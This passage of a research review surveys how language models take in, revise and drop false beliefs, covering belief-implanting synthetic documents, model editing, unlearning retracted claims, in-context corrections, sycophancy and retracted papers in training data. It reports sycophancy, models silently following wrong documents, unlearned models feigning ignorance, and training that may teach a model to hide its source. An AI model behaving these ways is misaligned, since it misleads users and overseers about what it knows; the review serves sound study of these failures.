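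The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It weakened when the tags matched reliability less consistently, and it depended on word order. Even in the first stage, the model learned something from unreliable definitions, since its answers were slightly worse than when it had no definition.

One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When the researchers asked directly whom a new string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this. When they combined both stages of training, however, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

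Slocum and colleagues varied how credible their synthetic documents looked by rewriting them to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. All three versions implanted claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

The two findings are compatible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage rewarded the model for distinguishing between the tags, while Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning did not reward using the source. Slocum and colleagues' models would have needed to learn from pretraining that well-known institutions are more reliable, and then apply this while training on the new documents.

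The comparisons also differed, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model saw both sources in the same training data, while each of Slocum and colleagues' models saw only one version of the documents, and those documents all agreed with each other. With 40,000 documents repeating a claim, a small effect of credibility could easily disappear. The random strings also had no earlier meaning, whereas most of the implanted claims conflicted with something the models had already learned.

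Krasheninnikov and colleagues show that a model can learn to use a marker of reliability, but not that it will treat the names of universities or journals as such markers. Their method suggests that warnings might work better if developers first trained a model on examples in which a standard marker reliably identifies false text. Developers could then test whether the model absorbs less from new documents with that marker. The test would need realistic documents, since the effect on short definitions was small.

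### An invented disease

Bixonimania, an eye condition that does not exist, is a well-known case from outside the laboratory. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it to see whether chatbots would repeat it. According to The Star's *Bixonimania*, they published blog posts about it in March 2024 and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) in late April and early May.

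The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the main author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up," according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

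Chatbots nevertheless described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Perplexity, a chatbot that answers from web searches, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, while others had only described discoloured eyelids and exposure to blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more common explanations such as allergies.

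The earliest chatbot answers came before either preprint had appeared, so the chatbots could not have been ignoring the statement that the paper was made up. The Star dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Gemini's came on the same day. Those answers may have come from the blog posts, or the chatbots may have partly made them up from the condition's name, as many models did with the invented terms in PhantomBench. Later answers could have drawn on the preprints.

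A warning can also disappear when someone repeats a claim elsewhere. Researchers in India cited one of the preprints in the medical journal *Cureus* and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. A model trained on their paper would have received the claim without the preprint's warning. The journal withdrew the paper in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the withdrawal to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the researchers disagreed. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the disease look more credible to language models, but she offers no measurement of this.

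Chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public, according to NDTV. Google said the earlier results came from a previous model. Other corrections have been less consistent. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact questioned chatbots again after publishing articles that debunked false claims. Grok and one Gemini model then correctly identified some images of Earth as AI-generated, but other errors remained.

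The bixonimania case does not show whether the models' answers came from training or from web search. Osmanovic Thunström designed it to show how web pages enter training data, but she also mentions chatbots' live access to the internet. Search seems the more likely source of the first answers, because a few weeks is very little time to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model. The source of the corrections is also unclear, since a newer model may have learned about the hoax in training or found an article exposing it through search. To tell the difference, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search turned off, using models whose training text ended before the first blog post, between the preprints and the public exposure, and after the exposure.

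## Changing or removing a belief after training

Repeating a model's pretraining to correct one refuted claim would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to adjust the weights of a finished model. Model editing replaces a specific fact, while unlearning trains the model to stop producing certain knowledge. Logicians distinguished between replacing a belief and removing one long before language models existed.

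### Giving up a claim and accepting its negation

The standard theory of how beliefs should change is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that also contains everything that follows logically from them. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes a claim p, along with enough other sentences to stop p from following from the rest. Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the set consistent. The philosopher Isaac Levi showed how to build revision from the other two:

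K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

When someone who believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism learns that it does not, they first give up the old belief and then adopt its negation. After only the first step, they have no opinion on whether the vaccine causes autism.

A retraction often justifies dropping a belief but not believing the opposite. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears from a friend that the book is a novel. The reader should stop believing that Cleopatra had a child, but has no reason to believe that she was childless.

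The contracted set can contain only sentences that were already in K, so it cannot include the news that the book is a novel. Critics of the AGM model object that people usually give up a belief because of new information, which they ought to keep.

Unlearning is meant to achieve contraction, which leaves the model with no answer, while editing is meant to achieve revision, usually by replacing one answer with another. Neither by itself teaches a model that someone made a claim and that evidence later refuted it. If a parent asks about the 1998 *Lancet* paper, a model that had unlearned the claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism could not explain what the paper suggested or why the journal retracted it. An edited model might deny the link, but it could not explain why without those further facts.

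### How a targeted edit works

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, is the basis of many later methods. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, illustrate ROME with the example of editing a model to name the Eiffel Tower instead of the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building.

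The edit targets the MLP in one layer, where a weight matrix W turns an input k into an output Wk. ROME first records k at the last token of the subject, here "the tallest building in the world". It then searches for an output v* that would make the model answer "Eiffel Tower". Finally, it changes W so that k produces v*. The simplest such change is

W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is v*. For any other input x, the output shifts along the same direction, v* − Wk, in proportion to the overlap between x and k, so an input at right angles to k is unaffected. The full method also adjusts the formula to limit changes to the outputs for inputs that are common in ordinary text.

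A rephrased question produces a slightly different input, so it receives only part of the correction. He and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the inputs for original and rephrased prompts averaged about 0.80 at layer 5 but 0.50 at layer 25. With the simple formula and inputs of equal length, the rephrased prompt would receive 80% of the correction at layer 5 and 50% at layer 25. In their tests on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, accuracy on rephrased questions fell from 92.5% for edits at layer 5 to 31.7% for edits at layer 20.

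### Why consequences of the old fact survive

A model edited to name the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest building should also answer that the world's tallest building is in France. After edits of this kind at layer 5, GPT-J named the new building 92.5% of the time and gave the right country for that building 90.8% of the time. When a single question required both steps, such as which country the world's tallest building is in, it was right only 28.3% of the time.

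Some of this gap existed before the edits. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J on questions that take two to four steps, such as who is married to the British prime minister. The model got 40.5% right before editing and 7.4% after ROME edits.

One cause is that a model works through its layers in order. Suppose a developer moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain with an edit at layer 5, then asks which country the tallest building in the world is in. The question does not name the building, so earlier layers have to identify it before later layers can find its country. By then the computation may have passed layer 5, in which case the edit has no effect. On such questions, He and colleagues measured 3.9% accuracy for edits at layer 5 and 10.0% for edits at layer 20.

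A second cause is that the edit can be too strong, so the model answers "Eiffel Tower" even when the question asks for a country. When the researchers excluded the edited answer, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121.

The old answer also remained among the model's ten most probable next tokens in 46% of cases. He and colleagues suggest that an edit adds a stronger signal without erasing the old one. The failures on two-step questions are better evidence for this than the 46% figure, because a famous building could be among the ten most probable answers even if the model no longer stored the old fact.

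Copying the edit into six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But it also spread the new answer to other subjects, and the share of related facts for which the model still preferred the correct answer fell from 76% to 17%.

Writing out the steps helps because it puts the intermediate name into the context. When prompted to do this, Zhong and colleagues' edited GPT-J got 19.9% right instead of 7.4%, though the unedited model got 39.5%. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) compared editing methods on a wider range of consequences, called ripple effects. Stating the new fact in the context worked best.

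### Editing in a denial

A developer might want to edit the negation of a refuted claim into a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, using nine recent methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In one example, the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". The researchers edited in either "is English" or "is not English", then asked the model to complete a sentence ending in "is" or "is not". The table gives the results of one leading method, AlphaEdit, for Llama 3 8B on one of four datasets, using this example to represent all the edits.

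| Edit | Sentence to complete | Answered "English" |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | "… is" | 95.6% |
| "… is English" | "… is not" | 73.1% |
| "… is not English" | "… is not" | 96.0% |
| "… is not English" | "… is" | 83.0% |

The last row matters most for refuted claims. Editing a model to deny a claim usually made it assert the claim instead. Across all nine methods, this happened in 76 to 86% of cases on this dataset and in 34 to 56% on the dataset where it was least common.

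Liu and colleagues explain that the edit links the name "Darrieux" to the word "English", and that the words between them have little influence. This is close to what the method optimizes for, since its objective is to make "English" the next word and it includes no example of when to avoid that word. The failure is therefore a reason not to use these methods for denials, rather than evidence that models can't represent negation.

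Even an ordinary edit often failed to change whether the model classified the claim as true. On the same dataset, the nine methods got Qwen2.5-7B to produce the new answer in 65 to 94% of cases, but when asked whether the new statement was true or false, the edited models answered "true" only 27 to 37% of the time. So they often completed a sentence with "English" but classified the completed sentence as false. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that edited models often adopt one consequence of a claim without the rest.

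A developer can avoid the problem with denials by editing in the correct alternative, "French", instead of "not English". But many refuted claims have no such replacement. For example, research has ruled out the MMR vaccine as a cause of autism, but there is no single known cause to substitute for it.

### What else should change

Even with better editing methods, someone would still have to decide what the model should believe after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is often unclear. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one. In general, learning that a claim is false leaves open many ways the world could be. Philosophers have tried to identify the one most similar to the world as previously understood, but they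 have not agreed on how to measure similarity.

The right change also depends on the model's other beliefs. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should affect the estimated probability that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. An edit usually comes without a source or supporting evidence, so the model has no basis for weighing it against its other beliefs. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of next-word training would make a model revise its beliefs rationally, since pretraining never requires it to revise anything.

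The argument is strongest for negations and loosely connected facts. It does not justify the failures on two-step questions, where the new answer follows directly from the edited fact and another fact the model knows.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so that they could define the right answer exactly. They took people, places and other subjects from the database Wikidata and made some facts depend on others, so that someone's place of education influenced their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of sentences about this world and used them to train a small model with 83 million weights. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

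Their ideal reasoner estimates probabilities by counting sentences, as in the coin-toss formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), but with one added for every possible answer. It treats an edit as 1,000 new sentences, or as just enough new sentences to make the new claim at least 95% probable, and then works out how the other probabilities should change. In one case, changing where Grace Stone Coates had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

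The language model learned the edited facts almost perfectly, but when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The average gap between its probabilities and the ideal ones on these questions rose from 0.34 to 0.59. It also failed to raise the probability of statements that the edited sentence "is true". Its probabilities already broke basic rules of logic before the edits, so editing did not cause all of the incoherence.

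The 1% may understate how reasonable the model was. The ideal reasoner infers a person's occupation from education alone, even though the training text also states occupations directly. This is correct in the world Hase and colleagues designed, but someone who had repeatedly read that Coates was a producer would not normally change their mind on learning that she had attended a different university. Hase and colleagues add that a larger model might do better.

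They also point out that most tests of editing replace true facts with false ones, as in the Eiffel Tower and Danielle Darrieux examples. In earlier work, Hase found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's mistake. Published success rates may therefore overstate how well editing removes a model's belief in a refuted claim.

### Unlearning claims from retracted papers

Unlearning aims to remove a claim without replacing it with another. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested it on claims from papers in Dolma, a public corpus used to train the OLMo models. Their benchmark, SciUnlearn, uses claims from computer science papers, medical papers and 91 papers that journals later retracted, identified through the Retraction Watch database.

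GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each: two multiple-choice, two true/false, two fill-in-the-blank, and two about whether a given reason explains an assertion. The researchers kept the questions that OLMo could answer and divided them into two sets, which cover the same claims in different wording. The retracted group has 141 claims. If unlearning with one set removes the claims themselves, scores on the other set should fall too. Further questions test whether the model keeps other information from the same papers and claims from the papers they cite.

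The first method, gradient difference, changes the weights θ by

θ_new = θ + η(w_f∇L_forget − w_r∇L_retain)

Here L_forget is the loss on the answers the model should forget, L_retain is the loss on those it should keep, w_f and w_r are the weights on these losses, and η is the step size. The update makes the unwanted answers less probable and the others more probable. The second method, negative preference optimisation with a retain set (NPO+RT), also does both, but the forgetting part of its update shrinks once the unwanted answers are much less probable than in the original model.

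The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one for the retracted papers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Question set 1 | Question set 2 | Cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, original | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference on set 1 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Gradient difference on set 2 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
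| NPO+RT on set 1 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| NPO+RT on set 2 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference on set 1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Gradient difference on set 2 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 63.4 |
| NPO+RT on set 1 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| NPO+RT on set 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 56.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying claims in place. OLMo's first run supports this because its score fell by 43 points on the questions used for unlearning but by only 6 on the others. Gradient difference had a similarly limited effect on Llama.

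Other runs fit the researchers' conclusion less well. When OLMo unlearned set 2 with gradient difference, its score fell by 41 points on that set and by 33 on the other. Some of this drop was general damage, since the score on cited papers also fell by 19 points. The settings for this run also gave less weight to retaining knowledge, relative to forgetting, than those for set 1. However, the average loss on the correct answers rose by 4.68 for set 2 and by only 0.33 for the other set, which supports the conclusion.

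NPO+RT made Llama fail on both sets, whichever set the method used. But Llama's MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 51.1% in one run and 56.4% in the other. The larger drop removed about a third of Llama's advantage over guessing, which would score about 25%. In the medical group, the same method lowered scores on both sets and on MMLU. Forgetting can therefore carry over to new wordings, but the clearest examples came with a loss of general knowledge.

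A model that knew nothing about the claim would still get about half of the true/false questions right by guessing. Llama's score of 1.8% therefore suggests that it was systematically avoiding the right answers or no longer answering in the expected form, not that it had forgotten the claim.

The computer science results show that true/false questions can be misleading. After gradient difference on set 1, OLMo got 68 of 101 true/false questions wrong in set 1 and none of 101 wrong in set 2. In the published examples, each claim has one true statement and one false one. If set 1 contained mainly the true statements and set 2 the false ones, OLMo could have produced this result just by learning to answer "false" more often, which would lead it to reject both a claim and its opposite.

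*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) proposes a better test of ignorance. It adds "I don't know" to the options in multiple-choice questions and counts how often the model chooses it. An initial refusal does not count as honest if the model gives the answer after a simple follow-up question. By this standard, some methods called unlearning aim for something other than ignorance. *LUNE* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes a model on substitute answers, so the model learns a replacement answer unless the substitute is a refusal.

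It is also uncertain how much OLMo and Llama had already learned about the claims. Paul and colleagues found that OLMo's average loss was 0.24 on samples from the benchmark, compared with 3.88 on samples from papers published in 2025, after the corpus was complete. But they had selected questions that OLMo could answer, which would lower its loss on them anyway. They did not use Llama to select the questions, yet it answered 85% and 76% of the two retracted sets correctly. Llama may have trained on the same papers, or the wording may have made many answers easy to guess. For example, some fill-in-the-blank questions offer only two possible endings.

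In computer science, unlearning one set tended to cause errors on both sets when the paper had few citations, but more often only on the set used for unlearning when the paper had more. Paul and colleagues suggest that the model stores the claims of well-cited papers more firmly because other texts repeat them. The evidence is only a comparison of citation counts in a small group of papers, but if the explanation is right, a famous refuted claim such as the vaccine link would be among the hardest to remove.

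## Corrections given in a conversation

A user who notices a mistake can correct the model in the conversation. This is far easier than changing the weights, but the old claim stays in the weights, and both the claim and the correction can influence the next answer.

The model should accept a sound correction, but if a user insists that the MMR vaccine causes autism, it should maintain that the vaccine does not. When the model accepts a correction, it should also reconsider any conclusions it drew from its original claim.

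Suppose a user writes that Maria's flight lands at three and asks whether she can attend a meeting near the airport at five. The model answers that she can. The user then asks it to ignore the landing time, which was for the wrong day. The model should reply that it can't tell whether Maria can attend, because the correction removes its only reason to think she can without giving it a reason to think she can't. If the user had also mentioned that Maria could join by phone, the original answer would still be right.

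### Keeping what still follows

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models on a similar problem. The models had to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. Every model got such questions right. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score, but the models were right in only 46.7% of such cases. When the withdrawal changed the correct answer, they were right 93.1% of the time.

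The researchers also adapted three existing tests. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The results in brackets are for models that first wrote a short explanation.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
| Tracking changes in a story (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
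| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

Except on the stories, the models often seemed to treat the loss of one reason for an answer as a rejection of the answer itself. Some of their explanations left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. Models varied widely around the averages. On the candidate task, Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17%, which is worse than picking at random.

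Telling the models to review the remaining evidence improved their accuracy by only about 3 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on a task raised accuracy on that task by 32 to 53 points, but fine-tuning on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points. The models apparently learned the pattern of each task more than a general skill.

An older test found the opposite bias. In *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024), a model is told that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It is then given a third premise. If this is "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", the expected answer changes from "she will" to "she may or may not". If it is another reason to study, such as having textbooks to read, the answer should stay the same. The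 researchers tested about 30 models and averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question. The best models scored about 50%, which a model could also get by never changing its answer. Most of the smaller models almost never changed theirs.

This result is weaker evidence of a failure to revise than it looks. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, and the prompt asked what "necessarily" followed. A model that still answered "she will" was reasoning validly, but its answer counted as wrong because the scoring used the majority answer of human annotators. The candidate task gives better evidence because its answers follow from a stated rule. Both biases may arise because models respond to an announced withdrawal without working out its consequences. Park and colleagues announced that they were withdrawing something, while the library question only adds a sentence.

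### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

Corrections can also come from documents, and some of those documents are wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with and without a document that contained an answer. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one in many of the documents. GPT-4o switched from its own right answer to the document's wrong one 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, the six models gave its answer 79 to 90% of the time.

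Models accepted a document's answer less often the stranger it was. For one use of the drug olanzapine, the maximum daily dose is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 45 mg with a document that gave that figure, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Models also accepted a document's answer more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. Both tendencies are reasonable, but they make models most likely to accept plausible errors on subjects they know little about.

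Later work confirms that plausibility matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% on questions that relied on its own knowledge to 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge. The paper also explains why two earlier studies seemed to disagree. Models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in a passage, but followed a false answer 96% of the time when researchers supplied fluent text supporting it.

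*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is unfortunate, because changing facts most need updating. The finding is also hard to reconcile with *ClashEval*, since conflicting training text should make a model less confident about such facts and therefore easier to persuade.

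Following a wrong document can be reasonable, because the user may want an answer based on it. Failing to mention that the document conflicts with the model's own knowledge is harder to defend. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models reliably got right. On multiple-choice questions, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models often mentioned it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

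In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to notice. The models rated the plausibility themselves, so experts might have ranked the claims differently.

Explicitly asking a model to correct errors helps only partly. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models received this instruction along with false information about questions they could otherwise answer. They corrected 48% of the errors and still followed the false information 31% of the time.

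### Telling correction from pressure

Sycophancy is the tendency to give way to users even when they are wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure, such as "are you sure?", from evidence, which gives the model new information. Pressure alone should not change an answer. How far evidence should change it depends on how confident the model already was.

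Take a question with two possible answers. The model has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability r chooses the other one. If the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

If an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model, the model's confidence in its answer should fall from 0.8 to 0.63, so it should keep that answer. A confidence of 0.6 should fall to 0.39, so it should switch. The model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is greater than the model's initial confidence.

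A model therefore needs good confidence estimates to respond well to the same objection in different cases. If it is 95% confident in everything, it will reject this adviser's corrections even on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, it can only accept all of the adviser's corrections or none. The model must also estimate r, and users rarely state how reliable they are.

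In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between samples. Gemma was too reluctant to change an answer it could see, but it also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

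Sycophancy may be part of a broader tendency to believe what is in the context. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this on four frontier models with multiple-choice questions in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). The models followed a false claim more often when its source had a higher stated accuracy. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference to how often they deferred to users, which suggests that they were not simply seeking the user's approval.

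The researchers also compared how often models adopted answers from a user and answers from a source described as reliable. Half of the suggested answers were right.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored the reliable source most of the time. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the reliable source and a user who might be wrong, but it readily followed both, and followed the user far too readily. Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy also made models less likely to follow reliable sources.

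Shapira and colleagues found evidence in two smaller models that giving way to users and accepting correct answers share a mechanism. They set 1,000 weights to zero, which they chose using only examples of giving way to users. The models then gave way less often, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and tools. Their performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

A test that measures only sycophancy can reward stubbornness. According to *FIGS* (2026), the SycEval benchmark counts every change of answer as sycophancy, even when the change is justified. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) avoids this by testing for both sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions. Even a model that weighs sources well can be misled about where information came from. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, a user who merely reported a tool's result influenced most models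 nearly as much as the tool itself.

### When models withdraw their own mistakes

A model can also correct itself without the user objecting. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied wrong answers that models could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet answer correctly when asked separately where she was born. The researchers placed such an answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of these answers.

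To find out why, Yang and Jia used probes of the models' activations, trained on right and wrong answers to other questions. The probes were poor at detecting wrong answers but much better at predicting which answers a model would withdraw. Shifting the activations towards "wrong" made the models withdraw more than 70% of all answers, including right ones, while shifting them towards "right" almost stopped withdrawals. The models had the relevant fact in their weights, but while answering, their activations often represented the mistake as correct. Uncertainty predicted withdrawals much less well than the probes did, so a model that seems unsure will not necessarily withdraw its answer.

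Some models also stopped too soon to take back a mistake. Forcing Llama 3.1 8B to continue by adding the word "is" after its answer raised its withdrawal rate from 26% to 57% on one dataset but made no difference on the other. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 85% and 90%, but the share of withdrawals that were justified fell from 90% to 78% on the first dataset. The study left out reasoning models, which often take back statements as they work.

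### Making a model treat the prompt as knowledge

Some developers want a model to rely on a statement in its prompt as fully as on something it learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to achieve this for safety tests, in which a model might behave differently if it knew it was being tested. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing the relevant fact before each document in a marked section of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that section and counted a response as belief only if it used the fact without mentioning the prompt.

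On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. When the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, for example, the model calculated Apple's age from that date and wrote that it remembered it.

This only partly worked. The model abandoned claims under repeated objections more often than models fine-tuned on a single claim did. A larger model with 27 billion weights acted on about 90% of the new facts, but at most 20% of the time without mentioning the prompt, so it was mostly following the marked section. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the smaller model's scores, but it may only have taught the model to hide its source.

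For ordinary corrections, a model is more useful when it names its source, because the user can check the source. This training also teaches a model to accept whatever appears in the marked section, so the training does not help it tell sound corrections from unsound ones.

### Comparison with people

People also keep using information they know has been retracted. Someone who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire may still blame the landlord after learning that the wiring was fine. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert investigated its sources in 1994. A 2019 meta-analysis, cited in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but do not eliminate it. Corrections work better if they supply another explanation, such as the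 real cause of the fire, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

Models sometimes make a similar mistake. In the story task, they failed to give the new answer in 44% of cases where the answer should have changed, although some of these errors may have come from misunderstanding the story in the first place. But in the candidate task, they made the opposite mistake by giving up conclusions that still had support.

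The causes probably differ as well. A person works from memory, while a model still has the withdrawn sentence word for word in its context when it answers again. A developer can delete that sentence and ask the question again, but this does not help if the model also learned the false claim in training.

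## Retracted research and records of refuted claims

Someone has to know that a claim was withdrawn before they can delete it from a model's context or add a correction. Journals publish retraction notices for research papers, and Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions, collects them in a database. A model might learn of a retraction from its training text, or software could look it up when a user asks about the paper.

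Training text often lacks retraction notices. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma corpus, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. peS2o contained about 12,200, nearly one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. A single AI model did the reading and no person checked these cases, so the figures are approximate. Models also train on web pages, which may mention retractions that peS2o doesn't.

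### Questions that do not mention the retraction

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 papers with known problems. They chose papers that had received a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because a model's training data is most likely to discuss those. Journals had retracted or withdrawn about 70% of them and corrected, replaced or attached a warning to most of the others.

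The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the paper's quality on the four-star scale of Britain's national research assessment. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have scored them low because they were retracted, or because a notice contains no research to praise.

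A model asked about a paper's quality might not mention a retraction it has learned about. So in a follow-up, the researchers took 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

| Answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
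|---|---|
| True, or probably or generally true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 6.2% |
| Not true, not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False by consensus | 1.1% |

About two thirds of the answers were positive. Some may have been correct, since a retracted claim can still be true, but at least one was wrong. The model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil of that species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

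The model's answers consistently expressed doubt about five of the claims, three of which were about COVID-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that its training data included a lot about these subjects or that OpenAI had added safeguards for them. In either case, the doubt would be due to the subject rather than the retraction notice.

### Asking whether a paper has been retracted

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access whether 161 of the same well-known papers had been retracted. All 161 had been retracted before October 2023. Given the title and abstract, gpt-oss-120b recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models described the rest as not retracted.

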